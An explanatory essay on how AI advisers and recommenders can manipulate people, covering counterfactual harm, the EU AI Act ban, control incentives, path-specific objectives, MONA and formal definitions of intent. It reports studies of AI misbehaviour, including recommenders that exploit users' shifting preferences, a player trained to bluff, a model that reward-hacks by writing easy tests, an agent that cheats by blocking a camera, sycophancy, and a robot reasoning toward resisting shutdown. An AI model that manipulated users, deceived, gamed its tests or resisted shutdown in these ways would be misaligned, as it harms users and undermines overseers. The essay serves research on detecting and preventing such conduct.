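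A developer can subtract harm from the training score, after multiplying it by a number that sets how much harm matters. Richens and colleagues tried this on a statistical model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole, which was learned from clinical trials. A lower dose caused 90% less harm than the dose that works best on average, and lost only 2% of the improvement.

### Which "without it"?

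Whether the 30 patients in the first row of the table were harmed depends on the choice of default. Richens and colleagues accept this and illustrate it with an example about golf clubs. Alice doesn't give Bob any clubs, although he would have liked some. She hasn't harmed him, so the right default is that she gives him nothing. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands the clubs over, so she harms him by keeping them. The only difference is what Alice owes Bob, as with the doctor and the stranger on the train who both know a patient's test result.

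Another difficulty is that something else might have caused the same damage. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. By the simple comparison, Alice did no harm, because Bob would have lost his clubs anyway. Richens and colleagues deal with this by counting only the direct effect of the theft. They ask how Bob would have done if Alice hadn't stolen the clubs and Eve had still stayed away, as she actually did. In the same way, an AI that tricks a patient into needless surgery harms the patient even if a salesman was about to do the same.

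But sometimes we do want to count what the action prevented. Richens and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops another thief from stealing $2 from him. In the second, someone shoots Bob painlessly to save him from being tortured to death. The two cases have identical causal models, but intuitively only the thief harms Bob.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes them to be below that level. Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions, but they think the concept can be saved as long as people may disagree about the default.

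One of their examples is a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with a human diagnosis, which would probably have saved the patient. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, and regard it as a strength that their definition can express it. That may well be a strength for a philosopher, but a judge would still have to choose between the two defaults.

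*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) makes a choice closer to the family's. It counts harm only where an expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the system's help, and it looks for settings that keep average harm below a limit the user chooses. This default suits a doctor using software better than it suits the patient. A patient deciding alone takes the drug every time, so an AI that wrongly talked 30 people out of surgery would count as doing no harm.

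### The test in European law

The ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act uses a comparison of this kind. According to the European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only where a technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken".

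According to the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. The guidelines also cite the EU's Court of Justice on consumer law to show that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way. The crash stories could therefore qualify if they led to significant harm.

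"Otherwise" remains ambiguous, because it could mean without the adviser or with an honest one. Suppose an adviser lies to the 30 patients who need the operation, telling them that the test favours the drug. The adviser's maker could argue that these patients would have taken the drug anyway without it. Compared with an honest adviser, though, the lie changed all 30 decisions. The reference to an informed decision favours the second reading, but the article isn't explicit. A patient frightened into an operation they needed would probably fall outside the ban on either reading, because the ban requires significant harm.

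Authorities don't have to prove that a practice changed anyone's decision. The guidelines borrow from consumer law, where it is enough that a practice is likely to do so. They also say that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because the fines are the highest in the Act, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines aren't binding and that the bans have applied since February 2025.

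In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that the bans took effect on 2 December. In the new text, "manipulate" means altering pictures or recordings, not influencing people. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, reports that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, so the ban on manipulating people still stands.

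The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The first test came in October and, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerned incidents at AI labs. Regulators may therefore not yet have had to decide what "otherwise" means in a real case.

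### Changing what people want

The Act's test, as adopted, refers only to behaviour and decisions. While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) argued in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that it should cover preferences too, because an AI could change what someone wants now and so cause harmful behaviour much later, when nobody would connect the two. The guidelines partly meet this objection. They count effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, and they cover harm that appears at any time, as long as it is reasonably likely.

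Changed preferences are a problem for the full-information baseline as well as for the law. Take the patient from the previous section, who used to want to be 50% sure before having surgery and now, after a year with the adviser, wants to be only 30% sure. Suppose the full facts put the probability at 40%. With those facts, the patient chooses surgery, as they would have without them, so the measured influence is zero. With the same facts a year ago, they would have chosen the drug. The baseline doesn't specify which version of the patient should decide.

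Franklin and colleagues also propose defining an informed decision as one made with comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and no manipulation. The last condition may be sensible in a statute that defines manipulation elsewhere. But we can't use it to define manipulation, because we would need to know whether someone had been manipulated before we could work out what they would have chosen if informed.

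### The average person and the personal message

Consumer law judges a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The guidelines apply this test to the AI Act, using an average individual in the group that the system targets. This benchmark is a less demanding version of the ideal reasoner, although the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that the average consumer may have cognitive biases. Courts have to judge what a typical reaction would be, but they don't have to show that any particular percentage of people would fall for a practice.

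Comparing a person's choice with what an informed person would choose is difficult when different people see different messages. Bermúdez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook users saw make-up advertisements matched to their predicted personality. Extroverts read "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)" and introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout". The matched versions led to 50% more purchases, though other researchers have questioned the study's methods.

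Suppose an AI has ten messages, each of which persuades a different tenth of its users and has no effect on the rest. A court that tests any one message on a typical user will probably find no effect, so all ten pass. But the AI knows which message works on whom, so it persuades everyone by sending each person the right one.

The guidelines allow authorities to look at specific individuals where the average is hard to apply, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised. The authorities then have to estimate what one particular person would have decided with a fair chance to think, and the company that personalised the messages is likely to have the best data for this.

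## Taking away the AI's incentive to influence the person

It is hard to estimate what a particular patient would have decided with full information. Another approach avoids this by checking whether the AI gains from changing the patient. If it gains nothing, training gives it no reason to learn how. Developers can often check this before release, without observing any patients, because they chose what the AI is rewarded for.

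### Finding the incentive

Everitt and colleagues gave the exact definition of an instrumental control incentive in 2021. It covers an AI that makes one decision after observing something, such as a test result. Call the observation o, the score U, and the variable we are worried about X. Let d be some alternative message the AI could have sent. The AI has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

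E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

E means the average. The right-hand side is the AI's expected score under its optimal policy. The left-hand side is its expected score if X took the value it would have had after message d, while everything else still responded to the message the AI actually sent.

The patient's graph is message → belief → choice → score. Suppose the adviser scores 1 if the patient has the operation and 0 otherwise, the patient believes whatever the adviser says, and the test favours the drug. The adviser's best message is "have the operation", which scores 1. If we keep that message but set the patient's belief to 0.3, its value after silence, the patient takes the drug and the score falls to 0. Because the score changes, the adviser has an incentive to control the patient's belief. Silence is only one possible alternative, and any message that changes the score is enough to show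 the incentive.

But an honest adviser also has an incentive to influence the person. Suppose it scores 1 when the patient gets the better treatment, and the test favours the operation. If the adviser reports the result, the patient has the operation and the adviser scores 1. If the patient's belief is set back to 0.3, the patient takes the drug and the adviser scores 0. So the adviser has a reason to report the result only because the report changes what the patient believes.

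Everitt and colleagues also prove a rule for finding where these incentives are possible in a graph. An instrumental control incentive on a variable is possible if, and only if, a chain of arrows runs from the AI's decision through that variable to the score. The patient's belief and choice both lie on such a chain, but the test result doesn't, because no message can change it. Whether a possible incentive actually exists depends on the numbers. For example, the adviser has no incentive to change the belief of a patient who would refuse surgery whatever they believed. The graph also can't show which of two incentives is stronger.

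The definition doesn't cover side effects. If the adviser's messages make patients anxious about money but the anxiety doesn't affect the adviser's score, then under the definition the adviser has no incentive to influence that anxiety, however much of it the messages cause.

An AI may also fail to act on an incentive it has. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between user tampering that a recommender could learn and tampering that it "exploits". A recommender exploits tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations couldn't change users' preferences. In their simulation, a recommender showed each of five users 30 political articles. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the articles to find out what they liked, then mostly showed them right-wing articles. These users rarely clicked on the right-wing articles, but seeing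 them made the users more partisan and so easier to please later. The recommender exploited tampering with every user except the centrist, although the graph allowed the same incentive for all five.

### Early ways of cutting the path

A developer who finds an unwanted chain of arrows can try to cut it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) discusses a system that answers questions and scores points when its answers turn out to be right. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may pull out and make the prediction come true. The system can therefore score points by changing the world to match its answers.

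In 2017, Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy in which a biased coin decides whether people read each answer. On heads, people read the answer and the system scores 0 whether or not it was right. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system scores 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The system can't raise its score by influencing people with an answer, because only unread answers affect the score.

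A medical adviser could learn to predict the better treatment this way, as long as doctors later found out which one was better. It couldn't learn to explain its advice, because its score would never depend on whether a patient understood it.

Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a recommender should be rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones, with the predictions made by a separate model trained on the user's original preferences. The recommender would then get no reward for changing the user's opinions, but would still be rewarded for showing posts that suit the original user. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change on their own. If someone develops an interest in politics, a system that relies on an old model of them will keep showing them very little political content.

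### Delicate states

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn these separate repairs into a general method. They start by dividing the world into parts that a developer can safely reward an AI for changing and parts that are "delicate". A part is delicate if it is both:

- Subtle: it is hard to write down a reward for it.
- Manipulable: deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

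A person's political beliefs can be subtle because there may be no ethical ranking of political views, and even if there were, we might not trust a developer to write it down. Market prices can also be subtle, because a law against market manipulation may forbid rewarding an AI for moving them.

Taking away the AI's incentive to influence a delicate state makes that state safe only if it is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already face influences from many directions and can think for themselves. A patient's willingness to have surgery may be less stable, because a careless remark can put them off.

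### Scoring an action as if the person hadn't changed

Farquhar and colleagues train the AI on a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate state. Suppose the delicate state is how sure the patient needs to be before agreeing to surgery. The calculation goes like this:

1. Pick a default action, such as saying nothing.
2. Work out how sure the patient would need to be if the AI had taken the default action.
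3. For each action the AI could really take, calculate the score with that figure plugged in, while everything else, such as the patient's belief, responds to the real action.
4. Train the AI to choose the action with the highest result.

If a is the real action, ā the default action, and Z_ā the delicate state after the default action, then

path-specific score of a = U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā, Z_ā)

The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action scores highest. If the AI acts repeatedly, the developer also has to make an assumption about how it will act later.

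We can try this on the patient who talks to an adviser for a year, where the adviser earns a reward of 1 if the patient has the operation. As before, the patient is 30% sure that the operation is better and at first needed to be 50% sure to choose it. That threshold would have fallen to 40% with no adviser and to 25% with a rival company's adviser. This adviser could say nothing, pass on a true finding that makes the patient 46% sure, or tell reassuring stories about surgery. The stories leave the patient 30% sure but lower the threshold to 30%.

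| What the adviser does | Ordinary score | With 50% plugged in | With 40% plugged in | With 25% plugged in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Passes on the finding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tells reassuring stories | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary training rewards the finding and the stories equally. If we plug in 40%, only the finding is rewarded, as we would want. If we plug in 50%, the adviser has no reason to share the finding, although the real patient would act on it. If we plug in 25%, every action scores the same, so the adviser has no incentive to avoid the stories. The default action therefore serves as a baseline, and the choice of default determines which of the adviser's methods are rewarded.

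Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate the figure to plug in:

- Policy baseline: simulate how the delicate state would develop if the AI followed some trusted policy. They consider this the most principled option, but it needs a good simulation of the whole system.
- State baseline: write a rule for how the delicate state tends to develop, such as "a year of pain lowers the certainty a patient needs by ten points".
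- Fixed state: assume that the delicate state stays as it is now. This is reasonable if it changes little.

In the table, 50% is a fixed state, and 40% could come from either of the other methods. The estimate must not depend on anything the AI's action affects, or the AI regains its incentive to influence the person. Everitt and colleagues' recommender used a fixed state, relying on a model of the user's original preferences.

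The frozen figure has to replace the person's state everywhere that state affects the score. In the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, an AI scored by Derek's initial preferences still pushes him into poetry, because his motivation also determines whether he writes poems. A path-specific objective that treated his motivation as delicate would calculate the score as if encouragement had no effect on his motivation, so the AI would have no reason to encourage him.

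### An ice cream and a recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river.

The standard agent pushes the person in and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and calculates its score as if the person were still on the path. The short way then earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way and earns 1. With a penalty of 11 for pushing, which neither agent trained on, the standard agent ends with −1 and the path-specific agent still has 1.

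The path-specific agent still responds if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. In a version where it took a random action 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. It averaged 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues think that in many cases we want an agent to adapt like this. This is less clearly desirable in an adviser, which would have no incentive to frighten a patient but could still benefit from a fear the patient already had.

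Krueger, Maharaj and Leike designed the other simulation, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks learn to predict what each user will click on, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Periodically, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst ones, and this selection favours networks whose users have become predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the platform, because they see nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They then recalculated the selection scores using tastes from each of the three estimates.

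All three versions slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, and the policy baseline did slightly better. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes still drifted, even when a recommender chose articles at random, because users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders changed tastes faster because they showed the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the simulated users' tastes aren't stable, so removing the incentive isn't enough to make the system safe.

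### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues connect this problem to an objection by Armstrong and Gorman (2021), who argued that an AI can influence something systematically without any incentive to control it. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and makes money when players buy weapons. If a new player loses to someone with an expensive weapon, they may overrate that weapon and buy it. To prevent this, the developer could have the AI predict purchases as if the player still had their original opinion of each weapon.

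This works if the match changes only the player's opinion. Suppose the player knows before the match that a plain sword is as good as a flashy, more expensive one. The AI then predicts that the player will buy the plain sword whichever opponent it picks, so it gains nothing by picking an opponent who has the flashy one.

Now suppose that the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to it comes to overrate maces but also starts to learn how to use one. The AI has data on players who both overrate maces and have some skill with them, and on players with neither the opinion nor the skill, but none on players who have the skill without overrating maces. So it can't tell whether opinion or skill leads people to buy maces. If it learns a model in which skill explains the purchases, plugging in the original opinion won't change its predictions, and it will keep choosing opponents with maces.

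The same could happen with the reassuring stories, which might make patients less cautious and also teach them what recovery is like. If the two changes always occur together, a model could attribute the extra operations to what patients learned and keep rewarding the stories.

The researchers who had defined the incentive agreed that its absence doesn't protect a variable from influence. They renamed the "control incentive" the "instrumental control incentive" to separate an AI's goals from its side effects. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than this suggested, because the AI can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating people on purpose. Another participant proposed plugging in the player's original skill as well. But players also learn other things from a match, and each addition makes the AI worse at selling weapons. He thought it would be simpler in practice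 to choose opponents at random.

Farquhar and colleagues treat the objection as a case where the delicate state isn't stable. In their example, a user is most interested in the content that would radicalise them. A recommender rewarded for showing interesting content will radicalise the user, even if its training ignores any gain from doing so. One example can show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues say it is hard to prove that a state is stable. A developer who relies on their method therefore has to study what happens to people as well as what the AI gains.

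### What the method needs to know

Experiments alone can't measure path-specific effects, except over a single step. Suppose that a message in the first week changes the patient's belief. The new belief affects their final choice directly, and it also affects how much certainty they want in the second week. The objective has to count the direct effect and leave out the other. To measure this, an experimenter would have to give the same patient the new belief for one purpose and the old belief for the other. Researchers can do this in a simulation, but with real people they have to add assumptions that no experiment can confirm.

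Someone also has to decide which states count as delicate. In their 2023 survey, Carroll and colleagues say that this decision and the choice of default both involve hidden value judgements. Farquhar and colleagues agree that choosing the delicate states is a complicated ethical decision.

The survey also distinguishes removing an incentive from hiding it. A company removes the incentive if it stops the system from affecting people, but a path-specific objective only hides it. The clinic still makes money when patients become less cautious, even though the adviser's training ignores this. If the clinic tries several advisers and keeps the most profitable one, it could select the one whose stories happen to work best. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that repeatedly retraining and tuning recommenders might favour long-term manipulation, even if each system trains only on short-term results.

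### The adviser who must change beliefs

In the table above, the adviser's best move might be to lie. If it invented a finding that made the patient 90% sure, it would score 1 in every column, because the patient's belief wasn't marked as delicate. Marking the belief as delicate too would remove the incentive to lie, but also the incentive to tell the truth, because every chain from the message to the score would then pass through a delicate state and all messages would score the same.

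Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found this in two small games. In the first, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and must defend or retreat. An opponent sees this move and wants to attack only weak players. The player earns 2 points if it isn't attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Without any safeguard, it learns to defend every time, bluffing when weak, and averages 2.9 points, compared with 2.8 for an honest player. When the researchers trained the player without the path from its move to the opponent's decision, it learned the honest policy.

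In the second game, the player knows which of three numbers is correct and the other person has to bet on one. The player usually earns points when the bet is right, but 10% of the time it can earn more by misleading the other person. It can earn points only by influencing the bet, so when its incentive to do that was removed, it learned nothing and gave the other person no information.

Sahbane and colleagues compared this with "shielding", which checks each new policy for deception before the player adopts it. The shielded player was honest in both games and did as well as an honest player could. But shielding needs a definition of deception and a safe reference policy to start from, and that policy is another baseline. It also tests every possible situation, which would be impractical in anything much larger than these games.

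In the patient example, a path-specific objective is most useful when the score depends on medical outcomes and the delicate state is something the adviser doesn't need to change, such as the patient's attachment to the adviser. The objective can't distinguish true messages from false ones, because both affect the patient's choice through the same belief.

### Incentives in language models

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied causal influence diagrams to language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) has since used them to analyse a training method for models that act over several steps. At each step, the model earns the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will turn out to be. The overseer judges this without seeing the consequences, and nothing that happens later adds to the reward for the step.

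They prove that, at each step, a model trained this way has a control incentive only on the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval. Ordinary training also creates control incentives on all later states and rewards. If a model trained this way advised a patient for a year, it would gain nothing in January from making the patient easier to persuade in December.

In one experiment on MONA, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that earned points for passing them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but very easy tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned fewer points, but its code did better on good tests that it hadn't written. Both methods used the same feedback, so the improvement came from removing the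 link between the easy tests and the later reward.

The model still has an incentive to influence whoever approves its steps. If the patient is the one who approves, the adviser gains by making each message seem helpful. The researchers say their method can't prevent sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, because a single reply is enough to earn the reward. Good approval is also hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) used a simulated world where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera, and replaced the ideal overseer with one that learned to approve. In the best version, the agent avoided the cheating the researchers were looking for, but it did what they intended only 11.9% of the time, far less than with the ideal overseer.

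Recent work on incentives has mostly addressed other questions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the diagrams to recurring decisions and to limits on what an agent can do, but mentions manipulation only as an earlier application. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) designs incentives for personal AI agents and measures whether those incentives change the agents' behaviour. It notes that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem, however well it is described.

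*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* found that leading models responded to incentives built into tasks such as bargaining, but that stating an incentive in the prompt wasn't enough. As the researchers had predicted, an incentive that was only stated had no effect in an inbox-sorting task. Testing a chatbot by telling it that it earns commission on operations may therefore reveal little about a model whose training actually rewarded them.

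*Resist and Update* (2026) applies a path-specific comparison inside a language model to make its answers respond to evidence but not to pressure from the user. The method runs the model on the user's prompt and on a version without the pressure, finds the part of the model's internal state that determines what it reports, and moves that part's value in the first run towards its value in the second. It did better than the alternatives the researchers tested. The version without the pressure serves as the default action, so someone has to decide what to leave out of it. This is difficult because a user who disagrees puts pressure on the model but may also give it information. If a patient writes "my last doctor was certain I don't need surgery", removing the sentence would remove both the pressure and a second medical opinion.

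## Which effects an AI intends

Two AI advisers tell hesitant patients the same frightening story about life without surgery, and the patients agree to operations. One adviser was trying out messages at random early in its training and won't tell the story again. The other tells it to everyone who hesitates, because its score counts operations and the story reliably leads to them. Both advisers have the same scoring rule, and therefore the same incentive, and their stories had the same effect. Carroll and colleagues use intent to separate such cases, since intent should pick out systems that reliably act on an incentive to influence people. An adviser may also never act on its incentive, for example if training settles on a policy that works fairly well before the adviser has tried the story.

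How much intent manipulation requires is disputed. Carroll and colleagues cite Marcia Baron, who thinks people can manipulate without being aware of any intent to do so, as long as they pursue some aim and are reckless about the means. Legally, manipulating a financial market requires intent in the United States but not in Britain.

### Intent in causal models and in criminal law

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) assumes that people choose the action with the highest expected score. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they wouldn't have taken the action had it not affected that outcome. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where Sibella will have lunch with his cousin Rufus, who is ahead of him in line for an inheritance. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if it couldn't affect Rufus, but he would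 still plant it if it couldn't affect Sibella, so he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

This rough version fails if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb. He would plant it even if it couldn't affect Rufus, and even if it couldn't affect Sibella, so he would seem to intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would leave Louis with no reason to act if they were all certain to happen anyway. Here that set contains both deaths.

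Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, worked from criminal law instead, so that what programmers take to be intent has some chance of matching what a court would decide. On Ashton's definition, an algorithm directly intends a result if:

- it could have acted differently;
- it can observe or infer the result;
- by its own estimate, the action could cause the result; and
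- it aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause it.

An intended result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Ashton also counts the necessary steps towards an intended result as intended. For example, an English court found that a man who bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official.

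The legal and counterfactual accounts disagree most about side effects. Suppose someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The passengers' deaths add nothing to the payout, so on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account the bomber doesn't intend them. But English law lets a jury find that someone intended a result they knew was virtually certain. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and Ashton defines it for algorithms.

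The adviser who favours operations is in a similar position. It persuades 60 patients in 100 to have surgery, of whom 30 needed the drug, and their worse health adds nothing to its score, which counts operations. If manipulation required an intention to harm, this adviser would not meet the requirement under a counterfactual definition of intent. It would under oblique intent, provided it foresaw the harm. Foresight may be hard to establish because, as Ashton notes, some algorithms learn which actions are rewarded without explicitly predicting what those actions will do.

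### A definition in three steps

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the counterfactual idea. In its simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends the payout, because he would no longer want the fire if the insurers were going to pay him anyway. But he would still want the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

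The same test covers steps toward a goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, operate the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes, because it could skip any of these steps if its result were going to happen anyway.

The simplest version doesn't work when someone has several reasons for an action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and none of these benefits would be enough by itself. Ward and colleagues therefore allow an agent to intend a set of outcomes, as long as no smaller set would be enough. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but the other benefits are enough without it, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

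Their final version ties outcomes to circumstances. For example, a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. The spy intends the submarines to go east if the mines are in the east, and west if the mines are in the west. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine picks the fatal direction at random, the spy didn't intend that, because it would have happened whatever the signal was.

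The formula is

average score of π ≤ average score of π̂ with Y fixed in circumstances W

π is the policy the agent follows, and π̂ is an alternative from a "reference set" of policies it could have followed. Y is a set of variables. Fixing them means giving them, in circumstances W, the values they would have had under π. The agent intends the outcomes of Y in those circumstances if the inequality holds for some alternative policy but fails for any smaller Y or W.

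The averages come from the agent's own beliefs. Suppose a man is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle, so he didn't intentionally cause his uncle's death.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal diagram has a path of arrows from its decision through that outcome to its score. The same condition identifies instrumental control incentives. Intent differs from these incentives because it depends on why the agent prefers its actual policy, not on what the best policies could gain.

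### What else the AI could have done

We can apply the formula to the adviser who favours operations, scoring the adviser by the number of operations per 100 patients. The result depends on the alternative policy.

| Alternative policy | Operations under it | Operations to fix so that it reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing | 0 | All 60 |
| Reports every result | 30 | The 30 on patients who need the drug |
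| Another adviser that gets 60 operations | 60 | None |

If the reference policy is silence, the adviser intends all 60 operations, including the 30 that patients need. If it is honest reporting, the adviser intends only the 30 unnecessary operations, because the others would have happened anyway. If it is an equally successful rival policy, the inequality already holds with nothing fixed, so the adviser intends nothing. The reference set is therefore a baseline, although it contains policies the AI could have chosen rather than states the patient could have been in.

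Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduced reference sets because comparing an action with every alternative can give strange results. In their example, a philanthropist can fund 5 schools and 4 clinics, or 2 schools and 5 clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1, and either programme costs him 1 to run, so he picks the first, for a total of 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. If the 5 schools were certain anyway, he would switch to the other programme, for a total of 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. Because the schools alone are enough to make him switch, he doesn't intend to support the clinics on this comparison. If the first programme is compared only with doing nothing, he intends both, because the schools or the clinics alone would be worth less to him than 8.

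Another of their examples shows how the choice of reference set can depend on a moral judgement. A man can rescue Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, or George, which wouldn't, and he rescues George. He intends to save George if his choice is compared with doing nothing, but he also intends to save his shoes if it is compared with rescuing Tom and Jim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set should sometimes include what society regards as the moral choice. For a medical adviser, the moral choice is presumably to report the test result accurately, so following this suggestion makes full disclosure the baseline.

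### Helpful and addictive recommendations

Ward and colleagues test their definition on a recommender, adapting an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans. The recommender scores 1 if its user watches something and 0 otherwise. Half its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and its data on their past behaviour reveals each user's preference. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Users watch content that matches their taste, and everyone watches addictive content.

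| Policy | Comedy fans | Drama fans | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match each user's taste | Watch | Watch | 1 |
| Show everyone addictive content | Watch | Watch | 1 |
| Show everyone comedy | Watch | Don't watch | 0.5 |

To find out what the taste-matching policy intends, we compare it with showing everyone comedy. Showing everyone comedy would also score 1 if drama fans were certain to watch, but not otherwise, so the taste-matching policy intends drama fans to watch. The addictive policy has the same score and the same viewers, so the same calculation shows it intends this too. Comparing each policy with showing everyone drama gives the same result for comedy fans. Both policies therefore intend people to watch, so we can't tell from intent alone which one is manipulative.

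This happens partly because the model has no variable for what is wrong with addictive content. We could add one for craving, which only addictive content causes and which makes people watch whatever is on. If drama fans had the craving anyway, showing everyone comedy would score 1, so the addictive policy intends the craving. The taste-matching policy causes no craving, so it can't intend it. The definition can identify a bad method only if the modeller has included it in the model.

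Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found that verdicts about intent can depend on which variables a model uses. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, the person intends the death.

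If we compare the addictive policy only with the taste-matching one, the two score the same, so the addictive policy counts as intending nothing, even though this is the comparison we care about most. The scores would differ if they measured hours watched, and addictive content kept people watching for two hours while a show they liked kept them for one. The addictive policy would then intend the extra hour.

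Ward and colleagues also consider users who fall asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender a high score that it did nothing to cause. Their definition implies that the recommender doesn't intend this outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular outcome wrongly implies that it does, because it counts the best outcome the recommender thinks possible as intended, even if the recommender can't influence whether that outcome happens.

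### Fixing the outcome and watching the AI

An AI's beliefs are hard to find out, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that uses only behaviour. An experimenter changes the world so that an outcome is certain and checks whether the AI changes its policy. If the policy changes, the AI intended the outcome.

They prove that this version agrees with the inner one under two conditions. The AI must find the best policy in every changed world, and it must depart from the alternative policy only when that earns it strictly more reward. Without the second condition, an adviser might keep telling frightening stories to patients who were certain to have the operation, because the stories didn't reduce its reward, and the test would miss the adviser's intent.

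Ward and colleagues apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers trained one AI on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the AI carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another AI, trained with coins in many places, changed its route, which means it had intended to get the coin.

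Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. But a first-aid leaflet could also contain instructions to call an ambulance and then chew an aspirin, and nobody would say the leaflet has intentions. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and they think it suits a system better the more the system behaves like a rational agent.

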